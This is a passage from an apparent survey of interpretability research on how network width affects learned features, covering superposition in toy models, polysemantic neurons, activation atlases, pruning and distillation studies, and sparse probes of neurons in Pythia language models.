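With more features and dimensions, a feature's share of the space can take many values between nothing and a whole dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity that an encoder gives to feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

The numerator measures the length of the feature's own direction. The denominator adds up that direction's overlaps with every feature's direction, including its own. A feature perpendicular to all the others gets *C*ᵢ = 1, and a feature that the encoder doesn't represent gets 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had earlier defined the same quantity in a different form and called it dimensionality.

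Five equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions make a good example. If each is active on 5% of inputs, their directions form a regular pentagon. Each direction makes an angle of 72° with two of the others and 144° with the remaining two. For directions of length 1, the denominator is

1 + 2cos²72° + 2cos²144° = 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5

So each feature gets 1/2.5 = 0.4 of a dimension, and the five shares add up to 2, which is all there is.

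Elhage and colleagues then made one of the five features rarer. At first the other features moved towards it, and its share of a dimension shrank slightly. When it was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the pentagon changed into two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The four common features now had half a dimension each, and the rare one had none.

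To explain such allocations, Scherlis and colleagues ask how much the loss would fall if a feature received slightly more capacity. If this marginal benefit is greater for one feature than for another, moving a little capacity to the feature that benefits more lowers the loss, so the allocation wasn't optimal. At the optimum, all features that hold part of a dimension must therefore have the same marginal benefit, λ. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above λ once it has a whole dimension, and gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below λ even when it has none.

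Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that the first tenth of a dimension helps a feature more than the last tenth. If returns increase, the best allocation gives each feature either a full dimension or none. In a simplified network that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, the kurtosis *k* of the features determines which case applies. Kurtosis is high when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. Features share dimensions only if *k* is above 3 and their importance lies between 2λ/(*k* − 1) and λ.

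For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise equally likely to be +1 or −1, the kurtosis is one divided by the probability that it is active. A feature active on 5% of inputs has a kurtosis of 20. It gets some capacity even if it has only a ninth of the importance needed for a dimension of its own. A wide band of features with partial shares of capacity replaces the linear encoder's cut-off after the *N*th feature, and the band widens as features become rarer.

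### Mixed neurons and broad neurons

These networks apply no nonlinear function to the compressed list, so they have no neurons in the sense of the first section. When Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to this list, features began to line up with individual neurons. They trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were active on at least half of the inputs, each neuron responded to one feature. When features were active on 12% of inputs, one neuron responded to a single feature and the other four each responded to several. At 8% and below, every neuron responded to several. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

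A small encoder may use the same neurons for several specialised features, as Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words in Pythia models. One neuron might fire on salmon, court rulings and Korean text. A researcher who inspects that neuron might conclude that it represents something very broad, when the layer as a whole represents three narrow features.

But a small encoder can also hold a feature that really is broad. Elhage and colleagues tested pairs of features that are always active together, as fur and ears might be in photographs of animals. When a network had no room for both, it stored their sum and lost their difference. With three such pairs in two dimensions, networks kept all six features separate when each was active on at most about 5% of inputs. As that share rose, the pairs merged one by one, and all three had merged by about 25%. Networks tended to put features that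 are never active together in opposite directions, where they can't interfere with each other. This suggests that a polysemantic neuron will often combine features from quite different contexts.

Two checks together can distinguish a broad neuron from a mixed one. The first is whether the neuron fires on members of the supposed category that were not used to guess its meaning. If salmon suggested the label "fish", the neuron should also respond to eels and trout. The second is whether a decoder that reads the entire layer can tell apart the things that activate the neuron. Shi and colleagues give a suitable criterion for this second check, which requires a single decoder to recover each feature with an *R*² of at least 1 − ε, where *R*² is the share of the feature's variance that the decoder recovers and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance.

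| Neuron fires on new members of the category | Decoder separates the members | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A broad feature, with the finer distinctions lost |
| Yes | Yes | A broad feature, with specialised ones stored alongside it |
| No | Yes | A polysemantic neuron that mixes specialised features |
| No | No | Unrelated inputs merged, or a decoder too weak to separate them |

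The encoder of width 2 lost information when it gave the canary and the salmon identical codes, since no decoder could separate them. In the pentagon, one of the two entries can be positive for three of the five features, but a ReLU decoder can still tell all five apart when they occur one at a time.

Whether two features look merged can depend on the decoder. In the two-feature code at the start of this section, a linear probe reaches an *R*² of at most one half, so a researcher who relied on it could conclude that the encoder had merged features that a ReLU decoder recovers almost perfectly. A successful decoder can also mislead, because the network may not use the information it recovers. Shi and colleagues cite a result of Hänni and colleagues that a linear map can read off whether any given pair of features is active even from suitable random one-layer networks, which have not been trained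 to use this information. Showing that a model relies on a distinction requires an intervention like the one Huang and colleagues made in their comparison task.

A mixed neuron also doesn't prove that the encoder lacks capacity. Two features on perpendicular directions don't interfere, but if those directions lie at 45° to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found mixed neurons even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and some training methods then preserve that overlap.

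Neuron sharing complicates comparisons between encoders of different sizes. Suppose a narrow encoder has one neuron for both salmon and trout, while a wider one has a neuron for each. The wider encoder may have learned a distinction that the narrow one had not, or it may only have given separate neurons to features that both had learned. Sparse autoencoders, covered in a later section, are meant to separate features that share neurons.

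### Interference as an explanation of scaling

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a similar toy model to study how the loss depends on width. The *i*th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to *i*^−α. A training term controls the amount of superposition by either shrinking the vectors that represent features or pushing their lengths towards 1.

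When superposition is weak, the network represents only the most common features, and the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ones it leaves out. If α is above 1, the loss falls at best as *m*^−(α−1), where *m* is the width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The scaling law in Michaud and colleagues' quanta model has the same form.

When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from interference. The squared components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so in a space of *m* dimensions they average 1/*m*. Two directions spread evenly through the space therefore have a squared overlap of about 1/*m*. The loss falls in the same proportion, so doubling the width *m* halves it, largely regardless of how common the different features are. When the distribution was very uneven, with α above about 1.5, the networks'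 loss fell faster, roughly as *m*^−2(α−1). Liu and colleagues observed this rule in their simulations and explained its two extremes, but they didn't derive it.

They compared the prediction with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix that converts activations into predictions. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/*m*. Apart from a component that doesn't depend on model size, the loss fell as *m* to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06.

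The exponents are close to −1, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. More than fifty thousand tokens can't all have perpendicular directions in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap was inevitable, and random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/*m*. Tokens are also a poor substitute for features such as "animal" or "French text". The larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so width alone can't account for the whole fit. Liu and colleagues argue that the losses due to width and depth should be about equal in well-proportioned models, which would preserve the exponent, but they didn't measure the loss due to depth. Shi and colleagues conclude that the results support an interpretation of the final matrix, without identifying what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

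*Emergent phases of superposition* later helped to connect the weak and strong regimes. It describes networks with 10,000 features of equal importance and frequency, of which 50 are active on average. Narrow networks represented some features with directions of substantial length and gave the rest almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The represented features always outnumbered the dimensions, and their number grew with the width until every feature was represented.

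The reason is that the cost of leaving out a feature doesn't depend on width, while the interference from including it shrinks as the width grows. The two costs become comparable at a critical width proportional to

*E* ln(*n*/*E*)

where *E* is the average number of active features and *n* the total number. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the expression gives about 265. With a million features in total it gives about 495, so the number of features active at once matters far more than the number that exist. Below the critical width, the loss depends only weakly on width, and above it the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*. When frequencies differ moderately, the common features come in first and the rare ones last, and the critical width is larger.

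In this model, widening a narrow encoder adds features, beginning with the common ones, which is consistent with the ranking by utility. Once the encoder is wide, extra width reduces the interference between existing features instead.

*Emergent phases of superposition* also mentions some support from language models. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow models to imitate a larger one and found that the loss stopped falling at a floor when the width was below a critical value of the same form. They attribute the floor to discarded features.

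*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the idea to how loss falls during training when width is the bottleneck. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the fact that the toy model has a single bottleneck, while a language model has many layers. It measures overlap using the gradients of the whole network with respect to its input, and compares different depths and widths at the same parameter count.

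### From toy models to trained networks

Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models to real networks, and suspected that the geometric shapes were at least partly peculiar to their set-up. The toy models also start from a known list of features. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, so researchers must estimate the features' directions before they can calculate its capacities *C*ᵢ.

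Most of these models also only store and recover features, whereas a real network has to compute new ones. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit that computing features can require far more neurons than storing them. If a fixed number of features are active at once, a layer of width *m* can store a number of features that grows exponentially with *m*. But a network of that width, with fixed depth and numerical precision, can compute whether both features in a pair are active for at most about *m*²/log *m* pairs if its design must work for any ordering of the outputs. A network built for one particular task doesn't have to meet that last condition, so it may need fewer neurons.

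It's also uncertain whether training finds shared solutions when a network has to compute. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that the network reached a lower loss than it could have by handling 50 features perfectly and dropping the rest, which looked like evidence of shared computation. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the network's design had added a linear mixture of the features to the target. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture, although they reported only single runs.

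Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks on the clean version of the task. Under squared error, the usual choice, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network shared its neurons among all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve features. The number of neurons was the same in both cases, so size alone doesn't determine whether a small network drops features or mixes them.

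## What extra width adds in image classifiers

Researchers can make pictures of what a neuron or a direction in an image classifier responds to. Between 2017 and 2020, they used these pictures and simple statistical tests to compare narrow classifiers with wide ones and to find out what a classifier loses when they remove most of its weights.

### Turning a direction into a picture

Feature visualisation starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels, using the gradient to find the small change that would raise a chosen neuron's activation fastest. *Feature Visualization* (2017) demonstrates the method on GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Searching real photographs for ones that activate the neuron is simpler, but a neuron that responds to pictures of dogs on lawns may be detecting the dog or the grass. An optimised image tends to contain only what activates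 the neuron.

Without constraints, the method mostly produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. One remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. A third allows only images that a separate generative model can produce. These look the most realistic, but it's hard to tell which parts come from the generator and which from the network under study.

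A single image can also mislead by showing only one facet of a feature. Judging from one image, a GoogLeNet neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When the program optimised several images at once and pushed them to differ, some had no eyes, and the set showed that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. The same technique revealed a polysemantic neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

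The method works for any direction, which leaves the problem of choosing directions worth looking at. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) takes them from the data:

1. Run many images through the network and record an activation vector for each. The original atlas used a million ImageNet photographs and one randomly chosen patch of each.
2. Reduce the vectors to two dimensions with an algorithm such as UMAP, which places similar vectors near each other.
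3. Lay a grid over this map and average the original, full-length vectors that fall in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each cell whose activation vector *h* points the same way as the cell's average *v*.

The last step maximises (*h*·*v*)cosⁿ*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is included because *h*·*v* alone would favour images that produce large activations even when the vectors are poorly aligned. The atlas covers only the kinds of activation that occur in the sample, and a smooth path across the map may not be smooth in the original space.

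### Narrow and wide networks with equal accuracy

Gilboa and Gur-Ari used these atlases in 2019 for an early direct test of width. They trained two networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One had 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and the other had 2,048, and both reached 99.0% accuracy. The narrow network's atlas showed the ten digits and little else. In the wide network's atlas, 4s with a closed top, 7s with a crossbar and 2s with a loop each formed their own group within their digit.

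An atlas made directly from the pixels had less distinct clusters and no visible subgroups, so the wide network had made these differences easier to find than in the images. An atlas of an untrained network was uninterpretable.

A data set with more internal structure contained digits shifted sideways by each of the 28 possible amounts, with pixels that left one edge re-entering at the other. Accuracy was 96.0% for the narrow network and 96.8% for the wide one. In the wide network, the activations for each digit formed a ring, and the position around the ring gave the size of the shift. The narrow network's activations didn't clearly encode the shift.

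The CIFAR-10 networks, whose widths were 64 and 2,048, differed in every layer. Only the wide network separated horses by the direction they face and cars by colour. The result for horses is surprising because Gilboa and Gur-Ari mirrored the training images at random, so both networks were trained on horses facing each way under the same label. The comparison doesn't fully isolate width, though, because they set the learning rate to one divided by the width, making it 32 times smaller in the wide network.

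The images that activated single neurons, by contrast, became less recognisable as the network widened. In the narrow MNIST network, they looked somewhat like digits, about as much as the atlas images did. In the wide network, the images for randomly chosen neurons were unrecognisable, while the atlas images were still clear. The wide network's activations weren't sparse, and Gilboa and Gur-Ari found no sign of a small subset of neurons that responded to natural-looking images. They concluded that the layer spreads its information over all its neurons, so each neuron carries less as the layer widens.

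This counts against the idea that features move into neurons of their own once a network has enough neurons. The wide MNIST network had 2,048 neurons for ten digits, so it was hardly short of them. A researcher who inspected only neurons could conclude that it had learned less than the narrow network. The comparison somewhat favours atlas directions, because each one, unlike a neuron's axis, is the average response to a group of similar real images. *Feature Visualization* reports the reverse ordering for GoogLeNet, where random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

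### Reusing the features for new labels

Gilboa and Gur-Ari also tested whether the extra detail was useful. They trained networks on one set of labels, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new linear output layer on different labels.

CIFAR-100 has 20 coarse classes, each divided into five fine ones. The networks learned to distinguish three of the coarse classes (aquatic mammals, fish and flowers), and their accuracy hardly depended on width. The new output layer then sorted the same images into the 15 fine classes, which include beaver, dolphin and seal, and its accuracy rose with width. The narrow networks had kept the information that the coarse labels required but lost more of the rest than the wide networks had, rather like the encoder of width 2 that merged the canary with the salmon.

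The output layer of a wide network has more inputs, so it can fit more complicated patterns even if the features are random. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every regression the same 50 principal components. Gilboa and Gur-Ari compared their results with a classifier on raw pixels, which reached 37.5%, but not with one on an untrained layer of equal width. Their experiment shows that fine distinctions are easier to read from wide layers, but not how much of this comes from training.

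Wider networks usually have more parameters too. To hold the number roughly constant, Gilboa and Gur-Ari made the narrow networks deeper in another experiment. The widest had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, and the narrowest had 20 hidden layers of 250. All of them first learned to identify how a digit had been shifted, which they did about equally well. The new output layer then had to name the digit. It did far better on the wide networks, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference.

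Wider layers improve accuracy partly because they lose less of the input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a layer with fewer neurons generally can't pass on everything in them. Digit accuracy rose quickly up to a width of 784, where it matched that of a linear classifier on the raw pixels, and only gradually after that. Gilboa and Gur-Ari acknowledge this bottleneck and treat the gain above 784 as the sign that wide networks learn useful features. On that reading, most of the improvement comes from wide layers preserving more of the input, and a smaller part from what they compute.

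### When more width stops adding features

If extra width always improved the learned features, the widest networks would have the best ones. Under the usual scaling, the opposite happens in the limit. Suppose that a network's output is a sum over *N* neurons, each activation multiplied by a weight of about 1, and the total divided by √*N*. To change the output by 1, it's enough for every activation to move by 1/√*N* in the helpful direction, since

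*N* × (1/√*N*) / √*N* = 1

With 20 neurons, each activation has to move by about 0.22, and with 2,048, by about 0.02. An infinitely wide network can fit its training data while its activations hardly move from their random starting values. Theorists call this lazy training. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) describes features in this regime as "stuck" at initialisation. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) calculates how far apart a hidden layer places different classes. Training doesn't change this distance in the infinite-width limit, but it does if the width stays in proportion to the amount of data.

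Gilboa and Gur-Ari expect atlases to fail in this limit. They note that a classifier with *k* classes uses only *k* directions of the last layer, so interpretable features could still develop in those directions even if the full activation vector barely changes. Their wide networks had not reached the limit, since the trained networks' atlases were readable, unlike the untrained network's.

The scaling of the network's output is a design choice. If the network divides its output by *N* instead of √*N*, each activation has to move by about 1 and features keep developing, however wide the network is. Vyas and colleagues used the general version of this scheme, known as maximal update parameterisation, in the experiments where they found early agreement between networks of different widths.

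The width at which networks began to agree depended on the task. About 128 channels per layer were enough for one pass through CIFAR-5m, an enlarged CIFAR-10 with 5 million images. Four passes through ImageNet required about 512, and a language model trained on Wikipedia text required about 4,000. The networks also agreed in their internal representations, including the distribution of inputs to a layer's neurons and the similarities that the layer assigned to pairs of images. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) also reports that wider classifiers with the same task learn more similar representations.

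By this measure, 20 and 64 neurons are narrow even for easy tasks, so Gilboa and Gur-Ari may have compared networks below the threshold with networks far above it. Going from 512 neurons to 2,048 might have added much less. The two studies' results are hard to compare directly because Vyas and colleagues mostly used fresh data at every step, while Gilboa and Gur-Ari reused the same data, up to 100 times for CIFAR-10.

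The measure of similarity can also miss fine distinctions. Vyas and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers by how similarly they rate pairs of images. If the first layer's principal components have variances λᵢ and patterns *u*ᵢ across the images, and the second layer's have variances μⱼ and patterns *v*ⱼ, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(*u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼμⱼ²)

The similarity score weights each match between features of two networks by the product of their variances. A distinction with a hundredth of the strongest one's variance in both networks therefore counts a ten-thousandth as much. Two networks could score close to 1 even if only one of them separates horses by the direction they face.

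Narrow networks that fell behind on the harder tasks did so systematically. Vyas and colleagues averaged the predictions of many narrow networks with different starting weights to remove random differences, and the average was still worse than one wide network. In a simplified setting, they found that narrow networks did worse because they had to learn more of the task through patterns that they learn slowly.

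*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that adding one neuron to a layer lets it produce every set of similarities between inputs that it could produce before, as well as some that it could not. The result does not show which of these representations training produces.

Training time may matter as much as width for subgroups such as closed 4s. If training continues long after a classifier has fitted its data, the activations for all images in a class tend to shrink to a single point, erasing the differences between them. This is called neural collapse. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) trained fully connected networks of four widths on MNIST, and the wider ones collapsed sooner. A warning sign in the size of the activations appeared an average of 62 passes through the data before the collapse. Gilboa and Gur-Ari stopped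 training their MNIST networks after ten passes. Their networks were convolutional, so the timing may not carry over, but the fine structure they found in the wide network might have disappeared with longer training.

### Width against depth

The control matched the parameter count by replacing width with depth, so it can't show which of the two caused the difference. A 20-layer network has 20 opportunities to discard a digit's shape when it needs only the digit's position. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a law in which the collapse accumulated across the layers of a wide linear network depends on depth divided by width. That ratio is 160 times larger for 20 layers of 250 neurons than for one layer of 2,000. If something similar holds for nonlinear networks, the deep, narrow network would lose far more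 of the variation within each class.

Nguyen and colleagues varied width and depth separately in residual networks (ResNets), image networks in which shortcuts carry each block's input past it. They compared layers using CKA. Very large networks contained runs of nearly identical layers, but outside these runs, wide and deep networks had fairly similar representations. A layer halfway through one network generally resembled a layer halfway through another, even when the networks had different numbers of layers.

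The runs of nearly identical layers came from a single dominant principal component that each layer passed on to the next. When Nguyen and colleagues subtracted this component, the similarity between the layers mostly disappeared. Linear probes for the image's class improved steadily from layer to layer in smaller networks, but hardly at all within these runs. In networks with such runs, deleting blocks from the middle lowered accuracy only slightly. The dominant component also differed between separately trained networks, even those of identical design. In networks that are very large for their data, some of the added capacity therefore goes into repetition instead of new features.

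Widening improved accuracy more than deepening did, but it added far more parameters. On CIFAR-100, making a 14-layer network ten times wider raised accuracy from 67.8% to 80.2% and multiplied the number of weights by about a hundred. Going from 32 layers to 164 at the original width raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.9% and multiplied the number of weights by about five.

On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep networks of similar overall accuracy and found significant differences on 419 of the 1,000 classes. The wide networks did better on classes such as seashore, library and bookshop, where the label describes the whole scene. On 68 classes of structures and geological formations, their accuracy averaged 74.9%, against 74.6% for the deep networks. The deep networks had a similarly small advantage on consumer goods, and the two did equally well on dogs. These results don't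 establish that width favours global features, because the gap is only 0.3 percentage points and accuracy on scenes doesn't show which features a network used.

### Removing weights from trained networks

Another kind of comparison uses a pruned large network instead of a small one. Researchers train the large network, set most of its weights to zero, and usually train the remaining weights a little longer.

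In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network. They counted interpretable units with network dissection, a method described in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). It finds the image regions where a unit is most active and compares them with the regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as a colour, texture, object or scene. Frankle and Bau counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap of the two regions was more than 5% of their combined area.

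The number of interpretable units stayed the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, and then fell along with accuracy. In the one run broken down by type of concept, objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts. After repeated retraining, with 11% of the weights remaining, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable. About 70% of those, or slightly more than half of the originally interpretable units, still detected the same concept.

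Frankle and Bau kept all 2,048 units that they examined, so they reduced the parameter count without reducing the width. Their result shows that most connections are unnecessary for these concepts, but not that a narrower layer could hold them. Pruning also didn't make the units more interpretable. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) did find more interpretable neurons after pruning, but the concepts were simple ones such as colours, and the networks' remaining weights had just been reset to their random starting values.

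A network can get worse at particular images even when its number of units stays the same. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such losses by training 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning. They tested which classes gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change, and identified images where the most common prediction differed between the pruned and unpruned networks. They also tried storing the weights at lower precision instead of pruning them.

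| Treatment | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, none removed | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, chance would produce about 50 significant changes. The first two rows are close to that, and the usual prediction changes for about 2,000 images even without pruning. Light pruning therefore had little measurable effect on particular classes. At 70% and 90% pruning, the effect was far too large to be due to chance, and the losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains.

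Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of the images without knowing which ones had changed. Of the changed images, 43.55% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. The changed images also more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20% versus 9%) or showed several objects. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the changed images more often had rare attributes. Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use most of their capacity for unusual examples, which fits the ranking by utility.

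Fine distinctions are overrepresented partly because any disturbance can easily push an image on the border between two kinds of crab across it, whether or not the network has lost a feature. Hooker and colleagues looked only at predictions, so they couldn't tell whether a prediction changed because the network had lost a feature or because the image was near a border.

### Newer work on pruning and distillation

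The pruning experiments of 2019 used convolutional networks, and later ones extended the work to transformers. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned vision transformers and added a control that earlier comparisons often lacked, a dense network with the same extra training. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of internal activations that was enough to reproduce the model's decision about that class. These sets contained an average of 15.0% of all activations in the dense network and were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in the main pruned models, even though the activations there had far fewer connections. Extra training alone changed the scores of individual neurons about as much as pruning did.

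Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, finding "sweet spots" of sparsity at which vision models were more interpretable and closer to human perception. Given Zhang's results, such a gain counts as an effect of pruning only if a dense model with the same retraining doesn't show it.

A result from language models seems to contradict the idea that rare features are lost first. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on language models before and after pruning. They counted a latent as surviving if the autoencoder trained after pruning had a latent with nearly the same direction. After they removed 30% of the weights from Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent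 fifth. They suggest that frequent features are more vulnerable because they depend on heavily shared weights.

There is reason to doubt this. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting weights shared fewer than 4% of their latents, while dictionaries from before and after light pruning shared 50–80%. A gap this large suggests that the dictionaries in the second comparison started from the same random weights. A latent that rarely fires receives few updates and stays close to its starting direction, so it would match its counterpart in the other dictionary however pruning had changed the model. Borobia and colleagues also found that surviving latents affected the model's output no more than the others did. They didn't retrain the pruned models, some of which were badly damaged.

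Distillation trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one, called its teacher. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compares the features of teachers with those of small networks trained without distillation. The small networks had many features that occurred in only a few images. The teachers had relatively fewer of these, used each feature on more images, and needed fewer features for each prediction. The ranking by utility would suggest the opposite, and the discrepancy may come from what counts as a feature. A small network can learn quirks of a few training images that a better network doesn't need, and a count of rare features includes both these quirks and real but uncommon categories.

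A small network trained to imitate a larger "teacher" network doesn't learn everything the teacher has learned. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) distilled a 152-layer ResNet into a 34-layer one under five settings and compared which pixels each network relied on. With suitable settings, the small network still concentrated on roughly the right part of the image. But in all five settings, its pixel-level detail was worse than that of a 34-layer network trained without a teacher.

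## How neurons specialise as language models grow

Language models are usually transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between tokens and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers that process each token separately. An MLP layer expands each token's vector into a longer one and applies a nonlinear function to every entry. These entries are called neurons. The smallest Pythia model has 12,288 neurons, and the one with 6.9 billion parameters has 524,288. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers used probes and manual inspection to find out what neurons respond to. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how selective whole populations of neurons are in models of many sizes.

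### Probes that read only a few neurons

An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't show which neurons carry the property it detects. A *k*-sparse probe can use at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, it identifies the neuron that best detects the property.

Each layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which form more than 700 billion sets of four, so trying every set is impractical. Gurnee and colleagues began with the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with the property and inputs without it. They trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on those. They repeated this step to reduce the number of neurons kept, *k*, from 256 to 1.

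They scored the probes on new text by precision and recall. Precision *P* is the share of flagged tokens that have the property, and recall *R* is the share of tokens with the property that the probe flags. The F1 score combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Precision and recall can also suggest whether a neuron's category is narrower or broader than the one under test. For example, a test text might contain 1,000 tokens each of French, Spanish and Italian, including 300 French nouns, followed by a long passage of English.

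| The neuron fires on | Precision for French | Recall for French | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nouns only | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| All French tokens | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All French, Spanish and Italian tokens | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All French tokens and 2,000 unrelated English ones | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The French-noun neuron and the neuron for three languages have almost the same F1, although one is too narrow and the other too broad. Low precision with high recall is also ambiguous, because a polysemantic neuron has the same scores as a broad one.

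Neurons rarely fit a textbook category exactly. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with high recall and low precision for passive verbs. It fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that modify nouns. Another neuron had high precision and low recall for verbs in general. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

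The method of choosing neurons made little difference. Choosing the neuron with the largest difference in average activation gave a mean F1 of 0.832, as good as searching for the provably best choice, which took about 180 times longer. A randomly chosen neuron averaged 0.573, so a moderate F1 is weak evidence that a neuron is strongly related to a property.

### Neurons that appear, split or stay the same

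Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features, including the language of speeches in the European Parliament, programming languages, parts of speech, 21 compound words, and facts about named people. For each feature and model, they reported the score from the best layer.

On average, the larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons, but the average combines several different patterns.

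Some features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. These included facts about people, such as their occupation, and some features of the context, such as the programming language of a file. Gurnee and colleagues link this to the quantization model, in which larger networks learn a longer list of increasingly rare features. But if a probe on a small model does badly with one neuron and well with 256, the small model also represents the feature, spread across several neurons.

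Small and large models represented other features, such as parts of speech and compound words, with similar numbers of neurons. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models even seemed to use fewer neurons than the large ones.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neuron splitting, in which several specialised neurons replace one broad one, could explain this reversal. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. They offer this as an illustration and didn't trace a particular neuron from one model to the next.

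Some invented numbers show how such a split would affect a probe. Suppose that half of all capitalised words are abbreviations, 30% are constants and 20% are shouting. In the small model, a probe for capitals reaches an F1 of 1.0 with a single neuron. In the larger model, the best single neuron detects only abbreviations and gets 0.67, two neurons get 0.89, and all three are needed for 1.0. The larger model would need more neurons to reach the same score because its neurons distinguish between kinds of capitalised words that the probe groups together.

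The idea of neuron splitting came from comparing neurons in language models of different sizes. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noticed several cases. A small model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers (written with the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f), while a larger one had neurons for individual hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Another neuron, for tokens that look English but are German in context, split into neurons for particular tokens, such as the German word "die". They said that they had not investigated splitting in detail.

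These are among the clearest examples of neurons becoming more specialised as models grow, but they are anecdotes. Gurnee and colleagues proposed a proper test: predicting a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower ones. If three neurons in a large model together matched a small model's capitals neuron, and each covered a different part of its behaviour, that would be strong evidence of a split.

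The larger Pythia models also had more chances of a good match. The largest has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and its best score could come from any of 32 layers instead of six. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues used probes that read *k* random combinations of the neurons.

### What one neuron contributes

Some of the neurons that the probes found seem to respond to one simple feature. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages use the word. Others fire throughout French text or US patent documents. Gurnee and colleagues recorded these neurons' activations on every token to rule out that a supposed French neuron responded only to French nouns. Their French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, so "French text" is only an approximate label.

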